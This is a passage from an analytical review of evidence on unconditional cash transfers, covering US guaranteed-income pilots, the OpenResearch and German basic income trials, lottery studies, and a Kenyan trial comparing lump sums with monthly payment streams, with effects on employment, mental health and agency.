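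Noise should mostly cancel out over many pilots, though, and the 26 smaller ones average a rise of about 1.4 points. That is close enough to zero to be chance, but the gap between them and the four large ones is less likely to be. High dropout, 37% on average, could explain some of that gap. If 100 people receive cash, 50 of them have jobs, and ten of the jobless people stop answering surveys, the measured employment rate rises from 50% to 56% without anyone finding work. Few pilots had employers' records to check whether this happened equally in the cash and control groups.

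The participants themselves may also have differed. The average pilot enrolled people with household incomes of about $19,000, well below the OpenResearch figure, and Corinth and Mayhew found somewhat larger falls in work where incomes were higher. However, they did not find that payments reduced work more when they were larger relative to income, which is a reason to doubt that the 30 estimates measure an income effect well.

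The four large pilots aren't equally reliable either. The Los Angeles pilot lost more than half its participants, so its agreement with the OpenResearch trial provides only modest support.

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment rather than undermining it. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots. The review reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings. For example, it reports that employment rose from 37% to 66% during Seattle's pilot and from 49% to 63% in Saint Paul's.

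The main difference is what counts as evidence. Corinth and Mayhew use only randomised trials and, where they can, compare recipients with controls. The Economic Security Project also includes programmes without random assignment, changes from the start of a pilot to its end, and recipients' own accounts of how the money affected them. Before-and-after changes are a poor guide to this period. In the OpenResearch surveys, employment among recipients rose from 58% at the start to about 72% during the trial. A before-and-after comparison would have made the payments look very successful, but employment among the controls, who received $50 a month, rose from 59% to 74%.

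In Ithaca, New York, the Economic Security Project reports a 10-point rise in full-time work among recipients, while Corinth and Mayhew list an employment effect of zero. Both could be correct, since people can move from part-time to full-time work without changing the number employed. Its memo also cites the OpenResearch trial's finding that single parents were 18% less likely to hold two jobs and had more time with their children. It omits the trial's overall fall in employment, most of which came from people's main jobs.

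Some of its other evidence is more useful. In Arlington, Virginia, 85% of participants said that cash let them pursue certifications and better jobs. This matters to them, and an average could hide it, but their answers can't show how many would have done the same without the money. The OpenResearch result is the best evidence on the narrower question of whether cash raises or lowers employment among low-income Americans, and it suggests a moderate fall.

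### Lottery winners

Lotteries also hand out money by chance, often in much larger amounts. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) followed American winners through administrative records and found that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The reduction was larger among richer households, and lottery players tend to be better off than people in cash trials. This may partly explain why the estimate is higher than the OpenResearch figure of 28 cents.

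The two figures also depend on different definitions of annual income. A lottery prize usually arrives all at once, so researchers have to decide how much of it a winner treats as available each year. They generally assume that people spread a windfall over their lives. Under the usual version of that assumption, OpenResearch participants would have saved about 90% of their payments and spent only about $95 a month more than the control group. According to Vivalt and colleagues, participants instead seem to have used nearly all of the money as it arrived, to buy things or take more free time.

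Swedish winners responded less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), David Cesarini and colleagues estimated that a winner aged 20 would earn about 17 cents less over a lifetime for each dollar of unearned income, and a winner aged 60 about 4 cents less. (Corinth and Mayhew quote the 0.17 as an elasticity, but it is a propensity to earn.)

In surveys of American lottery winners by Roy Kaplan in the 1980s and by Richard Arvey and colleagues in 2004, between 85% and 89% had carried on working. Supporters of basic income like this statistic, which is compatible with winners earning 50 cents less per dollar won. Someone who wins $100,000 and spreads it over 20 years has an extra $5,000 a year. At 50 cents per dollar, they would earn $2,500 less a year. A person on a $50,000 salary could do that by working two hours less a week, and they would still count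 as working. The surveys are good evidence that most people don't stop working as soon as they get a windfall, but weak evidence of how much they work or what they would do if the prize covered everything for life.

### Why work rises in poorer countries

In low- and middle-income countries, by contrast, *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) found that cash increased both the share of people working and household income. Hours worked probably rose too, though that estimate was less certain.

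The usual explanation is a credit constraint, meaning that people can't borrow for an investment that would pay for itself. For example, a woman could earn $10 a week with a $150 sewing machine, which would pay for itself in 15 weeks. But no bank will lend her the money, and she can't save it while she is short of food. A grant lets her buy the machine, which gives her several more hours of worthwhile work a day. The income effect still gives her a reason to rest more, but the machine has the larger effect. Crosta and colleagues add that looking for a job and keeping one also cost money. Where labour markets work badly, a household that buys animals or starts a shop may have to supply the extra labour itself.

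An experiment in Rwanda suggests that a grant's effect on work may depend on its size. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) compared grants of different sizes with a job-training programme, and reports that middle-sized grants raised productive time by 6.5 hours a week, while the largest raised it by only 1.1 hours, which was indistinguishable from zero. A moderate grant may pay for the tools of a trade, and a larger one may also pay for time off. But the experiment tested several grant sizes, so one of them could stand out by luck, and none of the programmes clearly raised the employment rate.

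The credit explanation is plausible but not proven. If credit alone explained the effect, cash should increase work less in the more prosperous of these countries, where people can borrow more easily. But Crosta and colleagues found that cash had very similar effects in richer and poorer countries. They also found no threshold below which grants did little good, contrary to some theories of poverty traps, although they consider their test of this weak.

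The American evidence fits the explanation better. OpenResearch participants reported no significant reduction in the obstacles that kept them from working, so there was little the cash could do to help them work. Participants below the poverty line also seemed to cut their earnings less than those above it, and rich lottery winners cut theirs most. The results from poorer countries therefore show that poverty can stop people from working. They don't prove that free money makes people industrious in general, and they probably don't extend to someone who already has what they need to work.

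### Whether chosen free time is a cost

When recipients work less because of an income effect, they are choosing how to use their money, so the fall in work isn't necessarily the warning sign that people who want to protect self-reliance take it to be. Nobody would count it against the programme if a recipient spent part of the payment on a better mattress, and it isn't obvious why an extra free evening should be different. Vivalt and colleagues make a similar point at the end of their paper, where they urge policymakers to notice that recipients highly value time away from work. The substitution effect is easier to object to, because people give up work they would have wanted to do if the benefit rules had let them keep the pay.

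When recipients work less, other people bear some of the cost, mainly through lost taxes. That cost was about 4 cents per dollar paid out in the OpenResearch trial and an estimated 8 cents per euro in Germany, where taxes and social contributions are higher. A government has to weigh this cost, but it would matter much less under AI-provided abundance, because output would hardly depend on whether a given person worked.

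That leaves the recipient's own good, and choice is an imperfect guide to it. A 24-year-old who spends an extra month between jobs may enjoy it and still wish at 35 that they had more experience. The OpenResearch participants who cut back were disproportionately young, and three years is too short to find out what they will think later. Some participants also had poor options. People who left work because no employer offered 30 hours a week may have wanted to work less rather than stop, and the OpenResearch paper limits its conclusion about the value of leisure to "the kind of work available to our sample".

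These are reasons to ask how people fare after they cut back, but they don't make working less a harm in itself. On the evidence so far, a defender of self-reliance can fairly say that free money reduces work in rich countries, that the reduction may grow while payments last, and that the extra time goes mostly to leisure rather than study or care. To justify withholding the money, they also need to show that the work benefited people beyond the pay.

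## Whether unconditional money improves mental health

People who give up a few hours of work and feel much better have probably made a good trade, but the case for protecting self-reliance looks stronger if they end up anxious or aimless. The two trials that come closest to testing this disagree. In the United States, $1,000 a month reduced stress for about a year and then made no difference. In Germany, 1,200 euros a month led to a substantial improvement in mental health that lasted at least eighteen months after the last payment.

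### What the surveys measure

In these trials, mental health mostly means freedom from distress, and researchers measure it with short screening questionnaires. The Perceived Stress Scale, for example, asks how often in the past month a person felt unable to control the important things in their life. The OpenResearch team used all ten of its questions, along with standard screeners for depression, anxiety and general distress. The German team used five of the ten and added the WHO-5, which asks, for instance, how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful and in good spirits. A bad score on any of these suggests that someone may need help, but it isn't a diagnosis.

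Life satisfaction is how a person rates their life overall. German participants rated theirs from 1 to 11, and gave separate ratings for health, sleep, work, income, leisure and social life. They also answered a single question about how meaningful they found their lives, which measured purpose. A parent with a newborn could be exhausted and score badly for stress but still rate their life as very meaningful.

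Researchers usually measure day-to-day mood, or how someone feels from hour to hour, by prompting people at random moments or asking them about yesterday. Neither team's main index used either method, although the WHO-5 comes fairly close. Money can affect mood and satisfaction differently. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, while their daily emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2023, Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers used better data on mood and found that levelling-off only among the least happy fifth of people.

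### A year of relief in the United States

In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) analysed the health results of the OpenResearch trial. In the first year, recipients' stress was almost 0.1 SD lower than the control group's, and they reported less general distress. Both differences had disappeared by the second year, and in the third, recipients' stress was, if anything, slightly higher. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern.

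Over the three years, with extra weight on the later ones, the estimated effect on the mental health index was -0.012 SD (95% confidence interval: -0.05 to 0.03). Even the top of that interval, an improvement of 0.03 SD, would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 51st, so the trial rules out almost any meaningful lasting average benefit. Participants had room to improve, since about 15% had high stress scores at the start.

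The trial also tested blood samples from about 1,150 participants for GlycA, a marker of inflammation that some researchers use as a sign of chronic stress. Recipients' levels were no better than the control group's. But this is a weak check on the first-year relief, because nurses took most of the samples two to four months after the payments had ended.

Miller and colleagues suggest several reasons why the relief faded. Recipients took on higher rents and debt payments without increasing their net wealth, so their budgets may have become tight again. Partners and relatives may have asked for more of the money over time. Recipients may also have started to worry about the payments ending. That worry can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the benefit had already gone in the second year, when at least twelve months of payments remained.

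### A lasting gain in Germany

Bohmann and colleagues combined mental health, purpose and life satisfaction into one index. During the three years of payments, the index rose by 0.379 standard deviations (SD) among recipients relative to controls. The difference was 0.331 SD six months after the last payment and 0.362 SD a year after that. The table shows the effect on each part of the index, in SD.

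| Outcome | During payments, change since the first survey | During payments, scores without that adjustment | 18 months after payments, change since the first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.306 | 0.237 | 0.278 |
| Purpose | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.314 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.426 | 0.335 | 0.336 |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.125 |

The adjustment matters most for purpose. Recipients happened to start with a weaker sense of purpose than controls, by 0.13 SD. If part of that gap was random variation on the day they answered, that part would have closed without any money, and a comparison of changes would wrongly attribute the improvement to the payments. If the gap was real, the unadjusted scores understate the effect of the payments. The true effect during the payments therefore probably lies between 0.12 and 0.25 SD, and the lower figure isn't statistically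 significant at the 5% level.

More than half of the adjusted gain in purpose also came from a decline among controls. The mental health result is more robust because recipients improved by 0.32 SD while controls hardly changed, and the effect is clear with or without the adjustment.

The direction of the purpose result matters more to the debate about self-reliance than its exact size. Even on the lower estimate, recipients are very unlikely to have fallen behind the comparison group in sense of purpose, as they should have if free money made life less meaningful. But nearly all recipients kept their jobs, so the trial can't show what happens to purpose when people no longer need to work.

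The components of life satisfaction changed at different times. Satisfaction with income was 0.68 SD higher after six months of payments and 0.35 SD higher when they ended, and the difference was indistinguishable from zero afterward. Satisfaction with work hardly changed for a year and a half, then rose by almost a quarter of a standard deviation. Bohmann and colleagues conclude that the lasting gains came from changes people had made in their lives, such as better sleep and more time with friends, and no longer depended on the income.

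That may be right, but the recipients hadn't run out of money. They saved about 450 euros a month more than controls, or roughly 16,000 euros over three years. Many probably still had much of it eighteen months later, and someone with a year's rent saved has a reason to sleep well that has little to do with habits. A follow-up after the savings are gone would better test whether the improvement can last on its own.

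The researchers also say that 91% of the effect persisted, which is more precise than their data allow. The 95% confidence interval for the combined index at eighteen months runs from about 0.15 to 0.57 SD, so the true effect could have halved or grown. About 30% of the controls didn't answer the eighteen-month survey.

Another weakness is that the team had not named these survey measures in the plan it registered before the trial. It had planned to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in participants' hair, but too few people sent in usable samples, so the finding rests entirely on what people said about themselves. To make it harder to pick favourable results, Bohmann and colleagues analysed every question on mental health and wellbeing from the first survey, which they had written before the draw.

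### Why the two trials disagree

With only 107 recipients, the size of the German effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the trials. Both used questions from the Perceived Stress Scale, so their results are fairly directly comparable, and the gap is unlikely to come from measuring different things. German recipients' stress improved by 0.295 SD, or by 0.246 SD without the adjustment for starting scores. The American improvement was 0.003 SD, and the upper end of its confidence interval was about 0.06. Even with the lower German figure, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times.

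The pandemic doesn't explain the gap either. It could have made the Americans' first year unusual, since a payment may bring more relief during mass lay-offs than in a boom. But the German trial started only a few months later, and its recipients were still doing better than controls in late 2025.

Diminishing returns can't explain why the money had a large effect on Germans with steady jobs and savings but none on poorer Americans. Many economists would have expected the Americans to gain more, because an extra $100 should matter more to someone who is behind on the rent than to someone who is choosing between holidays. Diminishing returns may well still exist within each country.

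Bohmann and colleagues propose that Americans lost some of the benefit by working less, because a job supports mental health in ways that pay does not. But their employment fell by only about 4 percentage points, which is too small a change to explain much. Even if everyone out of work as a result had suffered a drop of a full standard deviation, which would be an enormous harm, the average would have fallen by only 0.04 SD.

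Their main explanation is that each German recipient controlled the whole payment, while the Americans typically shared theirs with two other people. A single man in Leipzig can spend 1,200 euros on whatever would help him most, while a mother in Dallas may have to spend her $1,000 on car repairs and school clothes before she can choose anything for herself. The German team supports this explanation with a trial in Uganda, in which cash didn't improve adolescent girls' mental health when they had to spend it on their families' essential needs.

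Sharing can explain why the American effect was smaller more easily than why it disappeared. If the benefit rises in proportion to the money per person, a third of the money should produce a third of the German gain, or 0.1 SD. That is close to the reduction in Americans' stress in the first year, but sharing doesn't explain why the reduction disappeared while the payments continued. Bohmann and colleagues' explanation therefore requires something like a threshold, below which money brings brief relief but doesn't let people change their lives. Such a threshold is possible, but neither trial tested for one by varying the size of the payment.

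By the end of the German payments, about a third of participants no longer lived alone, and the average gain had not shrunk. This is weak evidence against the sharing explanation, though moving in with a partner who earns differs from supporting two children. A better test would compare OpenResearch recipients who lived alone with those who didn't. Miller and colleagues compared recipients by income, age, health, insurance, state and whether they had skipped medical care because of the cost, but not by household size.

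The American results are some evidence against another explanation, that Germany's health insurance and social protection left recipients free to spend the money on things that made them happier. If medical bills had used up the American payments, recipients' medical spending should have risen sharply, but it rose by only about $20 a month. Miller and colleagues also found no reliable improvement in any subgroup, including people who already had insurance and people in Illinois, where public benefits are more generous than in Texas. A safety net may still matter in ways that neither comparison captures, since a German who loses a job has more to fall back on than an insured worker in Chicago.

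The trials also recruited people very differently, and both ended up with unusual groups. The two million Germans who signed up knew how much they could win. Those who entered the trial were less satisfied with their incomes and leisure than other Germans who met its criteria, so they may have had plans for the money. In the United States, only about 3.5% of the recruitment letters led to a completed application.

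The difference in recruitment could also have affected the control groups. The American organisers kept the $1,000 secret partly so that people who missed out wouldn't be disappointed or angry. The German controls knew what they had missed, and if that made them unhappy, the recipients would look better by comparison. But each of them had only about a one-in-sixteen chance in the final draw, so few can have expected to win, and any disappointment would have had to last more than four years. Bohmann and colleagues compared the controls with a large national survey and found no sign that their satisfaction had fallen behind. That comparison runs only to 2023 and doesn't cover stress, depression or purpose.

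German recipients might also have given more positive answers out of gratitude, or to help a charity that campaigns for basic income. The team points out that recipients' reports of their own work matched official records, and that they supported basic income no more than controls did. Neither fact is strong evidence against this bias, since people can report their hours accurately and still exaggerate how good they feel. The uneven results are better evidence. Grateful people would presumably have kept saying that they were pleased with their incomes, but by the end, satisfaction with income was one of the few areas in which recipients hardly differed from controls.

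This leaves three serious explanations: individual control of the money, the broader security of life in Germany, and the kind of person who applied. The two trials differed in all three, so they can't separate their effects. Individual control seems the most promising, mainly because the simplest version of the safety-net explanation fails the checks in the American trial. An experiment could test individual control by giving some households one shared payment and others a payment for each adult, in the same city and with the same recruitment letter.

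### Smaller payments and one-off payments

The results of other American trials are mostly similar to OpenResearch's. Baby's First Years gives low-income mothers in four areas, including New York and New Orleans, either $333 or $20 a month for the first six years of a child's life. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 891 of the 1,000 mothers after four years. Mothers who received the larger payment had slightly more symptoms of depression (0.04 SD) and anxiety (0.12 SD), but both differences could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a reduction in depressive symptoms of more than about 0.08 SD.

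The larger payment raised these mothers' incomes by about 18%, less than half the increase in the OpenResearch trial. Duncan and colleagues accept that this may be too little to overcome the other difficulties that come with poverty, or that money may not affect these outcomes, but their result can't show which explanation is right.

In Compton, California, payments averaging about $500 a month for two years had no significant effect on mental health. In *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, West and Castro (2023) studied 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month from early 2019 to early 2021. Bohmann and colleagues list the Stockton trial among those that found no lasting improvement.

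There is at least one exception. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports that recipients in a randomised trial among Black women in Georgia had less mental distress and better sleep at both 12 and 24 months. This weakens any claim that relief in the United States always wears off after a year, though it doesn't outweigh the much more precise OpenResearch result.

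The most surprising findings come from one-off payments. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,243 Americans in poverty to receive $500, $2,000 or nothing between July 2020 and May 2021. For a typical participant, $2,000 was two months' household income. The researchers surveyed participants one, six and fifteen weeks later. They also asked 477 experts and 971 members of the public to predict the results, and rewarded accuracy. Both groups expected clear benefits and, on average, larger ones from the larger payment.

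Neither the $500 nor the $2,000 payment improved any of the main outcomes. At every survey, recipients of either sum reported worse finances, psychological wellbeing and health than people who got nothing, and those who got the larger sum did no better than those who got the smaller. Bank records, which 43% of participants shared, suggest that people spent the money mainly on bills and necessities. The harm appeared mostly in answers about how people felt about their lives, and less in answers about amounts of money or how often something had happened.

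Jaroszewicz and colleagues think the money drew attention to needs it couldn't meet. Suppose a woman has been ignoring a drawer full of bills. When $500 arrives, she opens the drawer to decide which to pay and discovers that she owes $3,000. She is better off because she can pay some of it, but she feels worse. In the economists' model, she gains over her lifetime because she tackles the debts sooner, even though the first few weeks are unpleasant.

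Recipients reported thinking more about money, needing more of it and feeling more overwhelmed by the needs of people outside their household. These answers statistically accounted for some or all of the harm, depending on the analysis. But the researchers didn't control what people thought about, and feeling low could make someone dwell on their bills. Under the model, a larger windfall might also soften or reverse the distress, yet the $2,000 group felt no better. Perhaps $2,000 was still far too little to pay off what people owed.

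Dropout may have exaggerated the harm, since 20% of the people who got nothing never answered a follow-up survey, compared with about 11% of recipients. After testing many assumptions about the missing people, Jaroszewicz and colleagues concluded that dropout was very unlikely to have hidden a meaningful benefit. The result is a good reason to doubt that a modest windfall improves poor people's mood. It is weaker evidence about a monthly income, which a person can plan around. The OpenResearch recipients also felt better at first, when this explanation would predict the most distress.

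### How large an effect is plausible

In low- and middle-income countries, cash improves mental health more reliably, but the gains are small. In a 2022 meta-analysis of cash programmes with and without conditions, Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen found average gains of 0.07 SD in mental health and 0.13 SD in life satisfaction. A 2021 review by Jimena Romero and colleagues also found benefits. Crosta and colleagues looked only at unconditional programmes and estimated a gain of about 0.1 SD in psychological wellbeing, for a median payment of $29 a month.

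The German effect on mental health is about four times McGuire and colleagues' average, even though the German recipients were already far better off. The German payments were much larger than those in most of the poorer countries' programmes, so a bigger effect isn't absurd. But two other comparisons suggest some caution.

Miller and colleagues calculated how much mental health should improve if the link between income and mental health in their control group existed entirely because money makes people healthier. Under that assumption, another $11,400 a year would improve mental health by 0.068 SD. The true effect should be smaller, because depression and anxiety surely also make it harder to earn. On this estimate, even with the full effect, the payments would have improved the American participants' mental health only modestly.

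Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) studied Swedes who had won large lottery prizes. They found no improvement in mental health and a long-term gain in life satisfaction of 0.034 standard deviations (SD) for every $100,000. The German recipients got 43,200 euros in total, and their overall life satisfaction rose by 0.351 SD, roughly twenty times as much per dollar. Other lottery studies have had mixed results, with some finding better mental health and one finding hints of harm.

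Bohmann and colleagues argue that a guaranteed monthly income is better for people than a windfall because it gives them a regular reminder that they are secure and spares them the worry of managing a large sum. That could explain part of the difference, but the payment schedule is unlikely to account for a factor of twenty. The German payments probably improved mental health, but by less than the headline figure. Another trial with several hundred recipients would be more useful than further analysis of these 107.

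### Getting used to money

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's wellbeing to drift back towards its earlier level after their circumstances change. People enjoy a new flat for some months and then get used to it. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, which found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 people from the same area. The study is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it included so few people and did not measure how happy the winners had been before they won.

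Recipients may end up no happier than controls either because the payment was too small or because they adapted to it. A larger payment might work in the first case, but if people adapt, the bigger boost it brings may also fade, and even great abundance might do little for how people feel in the long run.

A payment too small to matter should have no effect at any point, whereas if recipients adapt to the money, an early benefit should shrink as the payments continue. The Baby's First Years results fit the first explanation better, since earlier studies of the same mothers also found little effect on their health. The OpenResearch results fit the second better, because recipients' stress fell and then returned to the control group's level.

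However, renewed financial pressure could also have produced that rise and fall. Recipients had less trouble affording food in the first year, but that advantage disappeared too. Adaptation doesn't explain this as easily, because people who had got used to having enough to eat would have little reason to report going short again. The food result suggests that some of the pressure on their budgets had returned. Higher rents and debt payments could have caused this, and inflation had cut the value of $1,000 by about 15% by the end of the trial.

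In Germany, satisfaction with income fell by half while the payments stayed the same, much as we would expect if people adapted to having more money, although inflation probably contributed too. Mental health, purpose and overall life satisfaction did not decline. People may therefore adapt to a higher income without adapting to what they do with it. This would make sense if people soon get used to a bank balance but enjoy an evening with friends each time.

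A trial could better separate the explanations by randomly varying the size of a monthly payment and following people from the first month until well after the last. If the payments were just too small, larger ones should bring a lasting gain. If people had adapted, they should feel worse than controls for a while after the payments stop, because they had come to take the money for granted. The German recipients showed no such dip, though their savings may have cushioned the loss. The Americans, who saved little on balance, would be a stricter test, and Miller and colleagues hope to follow them for longer.

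## Agency and the form of the gift

Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments did lasting good because they gave people agency. OpenResearch makes a similar claim about its American recipients, whose mental health improved only briefly. Both claims can be true, because "agency" refers to at least three different things in these studies.

Agency can mean having more options. A hairdresser who starts receiving $1,000 a month could save the deposit on her own salon in half a year, which she couldn't do before. Agency can also mean feeling in control, which surveys of perceived autonomy measure, or carrying out plans, such as opening the salon.

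Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The hairdresser may have the deposit in the bank and still feel that her landlord and boss run her life, or she may feel free and never look at a lease. In London and Heidari's notation, the payment enlarges *Q*, the set of lives she could lead, but *Q* doesn't measure whether she feels in charge or which of those lives she leads.

Options are the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers mostly see the ones people use. If someone can now afford to leave a bad job but decides to stay, an employment survey shows no change.

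### American recipients planned more than they started

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) defines agency as the ability and resources to think about, plan and pursue goals that fit one's values. Money is a resource, so by that definition an extra $1,000 a month raises agency as soon as it arrives. How recipients used the money is more informative.

Recipients planned somewhat more than controls. They were 5% more likely to say they had a budget, 8% more likely to report planning for large expenses and, by the end of the trial, 6 percentage points more likely to say they intended to get more education. One recipient, Kendra, told the researchers, "I feel more in control of my destiny," but the average changes were small. Recipients spent about 20 extra minutes a month on their finances and rated their desire to plan for the future 1.5% higher than controls did on a seven-point scale. They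 may have budgeted more partly because they had more money to budget.

Business plans show the gap between intending and doing most clearly. Recipients were 3 percentage points more likely than controls to have an idea for a business, and 5 points more likely by the third year. They were also more willing to take financial risks, both in what they told interviewers and in choices with real money at stake. But Vivalt and colleagues found no significant rise in businesses started. The data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points. The estimate grew over time and came close to significance in the third year, so a few extra businesses may well have appeared late in the trial.

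OpenResearch reports clear gains for some groups. In the third year, 43% of Black recipients said they had started or helped to start a business, against 34% of Black controls. For women, the figures were 36% and 31%. OpenResearch suggests that the cash took the place of bank loans, which lenders refuse to Black entrepreneurs more often. That is plausible, but Vivalt and colleagues list only comparisons by age and education as planned in advance for business outcomes. Also, if these groups made large gains while the average barely changed, other recipients would have started fewer businesses than their controls, and a lack of bank loans wouldn't explain that.

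Education followed a similar pattern. In the final year, recipients were 3.3 percentage points more likely to report being in education or job training, but most of the education results were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. College records showed no significant increase in enrolment or degrees. Three years may be too short for someone who needs a year to choose a course and another to get in.

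Moving house is a better example of people using a new option. Over the trial, 12% of control households moved to a different local labour market, and the payments appear to have raised that share by 1.8 percentage points, mostly in the first year. The places recipients moved to didn't have noticeably better job prospects. Recipients may have moved for other reasons, such as to be near family, and those moves count as agency too.

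The evidence that recipients became choosier about jobs is weak. Over three months, they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs than controls, who applied for 5.5, and they were more likely to say they would only take work that was interesting or had flexible hours. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and the two groups applied for very similar kinds of jobs. Fewer applications could mean more careful choices or less effort, and the results don't show which, since recipients didn't end up in better jobs.

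### German recipients felt more in control

Bohmann and colleagues measured control directly by asking participants, in every survey after the payments began, how autonomous they felt in their own lives. Recipients scored 0.32 SD higher than the control group on average. The survey before the payments didn't include this question, so the researchers couldn't check whether the two groups already differed. Recipients had initially scored slightly lower on sense of purpose, which makes a large initial advantage in autonomy unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

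At the end of the three years, recipients also described in their own words how the money had affected them. They mentioned financial security in 72% of the answers and greater freedom of choice in 25%, and 8% of recipients said the money had made no difference.

Recipients' lives mostly changed in undramatic ways. They saved more than a third of each payment, and the share with less than 10,000 euros in assets fell by 14 percentage points. They gave about 155 euros a month to charity, family and friends, compared with about 62 for controls, a difference of 7 to 8% of the payment. They also spent about 190 euros a month more than controls on travel and 37 more on leisure, and saw their friends for 1.3 hours a week more than controls, who averaged 8.5 hours.

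Recipients probably slept more as well, though this is less certain. Since the first survey, they had gained 2.5 hours of sleep a week relative to controls, or about 20 minutes a night, but more than half of that gap arose because controls began sleeping less. A plain comparison of the two groups gives a difference of 1.2 hours a week, which could be due to chance.

All of these analyses, including the one on autonomy, were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them before seeing the data. Eight of the 22 outcomes in the main table of life changes look significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The results for saving and for giving to family and friends are strong enough to take at face value, but any single modest result, such as the extra spending on travel, deserves more caution.

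The trial doesn't show that these changes improved recipients' mental health, because it randomly assigned money but not friendships or sleep. The changes probably did help, but better mental health probably also led to some of them, since a man whose depression lifts may start calling his friends again.

The German recipients felt more in control even though they mostly kept the same employers and did not clearly spend more time on education. Their savings may explain this. Someone with 16,000 euros in the bank can leave a bad job next month, so if she stays, she is there by choice. The American recipients had more ambitions but smaller savings.

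### A lump sum, a short stream and a long promise

Monthly payments are an awkward way to fund anything with a large upfront cost, which may be one reason why so many American business ideas remained ideas. A trial in rural Kenya tested this by giving similar amounts of money in different forms. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report results from 295 villages in two of the country's poorer counties, where the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in 195 villages, about 23,000 people in all. They drew lots to sort the villages into four groups:

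- In 71 villages, each adult got a lump sum of about $500, in two instalments two months apart.
- In 80 villages, each adult got $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for two years.
- In 44 villages, each adult got the same monthly payment with a promise that it would continue for twelve years.
- The remaining 100 villages got nothing.

The researchers surveyed people in late 2019 and early 2020, shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then, households in the three paid groups had received nearly the same total, though the lump-sum group had received about 10% more. The groups differed mainly in when they had received the money and how much more they expected to receive.

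| Difference from unpaid villages | Lump sum | Two years | Twelve years | Average in unpaid villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprises per village, including farms | +14.7 | +3.4† | +9.9 | 73.2 |
| Enterprises' revenue minus costs | +65% | +27%† | +52% | |
| Household income per year, without the payments | +$1,275 | +$672† | +$503† | $2,518 |
| Hours worked per household per year | +79† | +110† | +62† | 2,752 |
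| Hours of work for wages | -27† | -69† | -100 | 1,032 |
| Share with a high depression score | -4 points | -7 points | -8 points | 47% |

† Not statistically significant at the 5% level. Dollar amounts in the table are adjusted for Kenyan prices.

No form of payment reduced total work. People promised twelve years of payments worked fewer hours for employers and more in their own businesses, mostly small shops. The lump sum clearly did more for enterprises than the two-year stream. The twelve-year promise fell between them, and its lead over the two-year stream could be due to chance. The income estimates are very imprecise, and the lump sum could plausibly have raised income by anywhere from about $150 to $2,400 a year.

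Banerjee and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a short stream might lead to less investment than the other two. A household's wealth next month is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *R*ₜ(*w*ₜ − *c*ₜ + *y*ₜ)

where *w* is its wealth now, *c* is what it spends, *y* is its income including any payment, and *R* is the return on whatever is left. Villagers have no safe place to keep cash, so savings slowly lose value and *R* is below 1. Some households know of a business that would push *R* well above 1, but only after they pay a one-off cost, *I*. Nobody will lend them the money, so *w* can't go below zero.

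Suppose a shop costs $2,900 to open, nearly as much as a household gets from the programme over two years. A family with the lump sum can open it immediately. A family paid over two years has to save while its savings lose value, and by the time it can afford the shop, the payments that would have helped stock it are about to end. It does better to spend the money on food and schooling. A family promised twelve years of payments has to save just as slowly, but it has ten more years of payments to put into the business, so it saves and invests. When the researchers halved the cost of the shop in the model, all three families opened one immediately.

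The villagers' savings habits fit this account. Many belonged to savings clubs whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot, which turns small sums into a large one. People in villages that received no transfers paid about $275 a year into these clubs. Those promised twelve years of transfers paid about $190 a year more than that, and the two-year group paid $22 more.

Other explanations are possible. Someone who knows that the next decade's maize is paid for may take more risks. A woman thinking of opening a shop may also notice that all her neighbours will have money to spend for twelve years. That second effect requires a whole village to be paid, so lump sums for scattered recipients in Texas might do less. The $2,000 that Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave to poor Americans did not improve their finances, though it was much smaller, relative to the cost of starting a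 local business, than the village payments.

The lump sum reduced depression only about half as much as the twelve-year promise did. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because lump-sum recipients had already invested their money and had no more coming if the investments failed. The two-year group had the largest estimated rise in household spending and was the only one whose children showed signs of better growth, while exam results improved only in the lump-sum villages. The best form therefore depends on which outcomes matter most, which a provider has to decide or let recipients decide.

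The twelve-year promise also produced the oddest result in the trial. The researchers measured people's locus of control, which is how far they believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. In the twelve-year group it fell by 0.20 from an average of 16.75, and Banerjee and colleagues write that the promise "seems to disempower the households even as it makes them happier". The fall isn't significant at the 5% level and may be due to chance. But it makes sense that someone who will live partly on a foreign charity's money until 2030 would rate outside forces as more important. If that explains the fall, the villagers' answers were accurate. They may have felt less in control even though they had more options and had opened more businesses.

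### What happened to the businesses later

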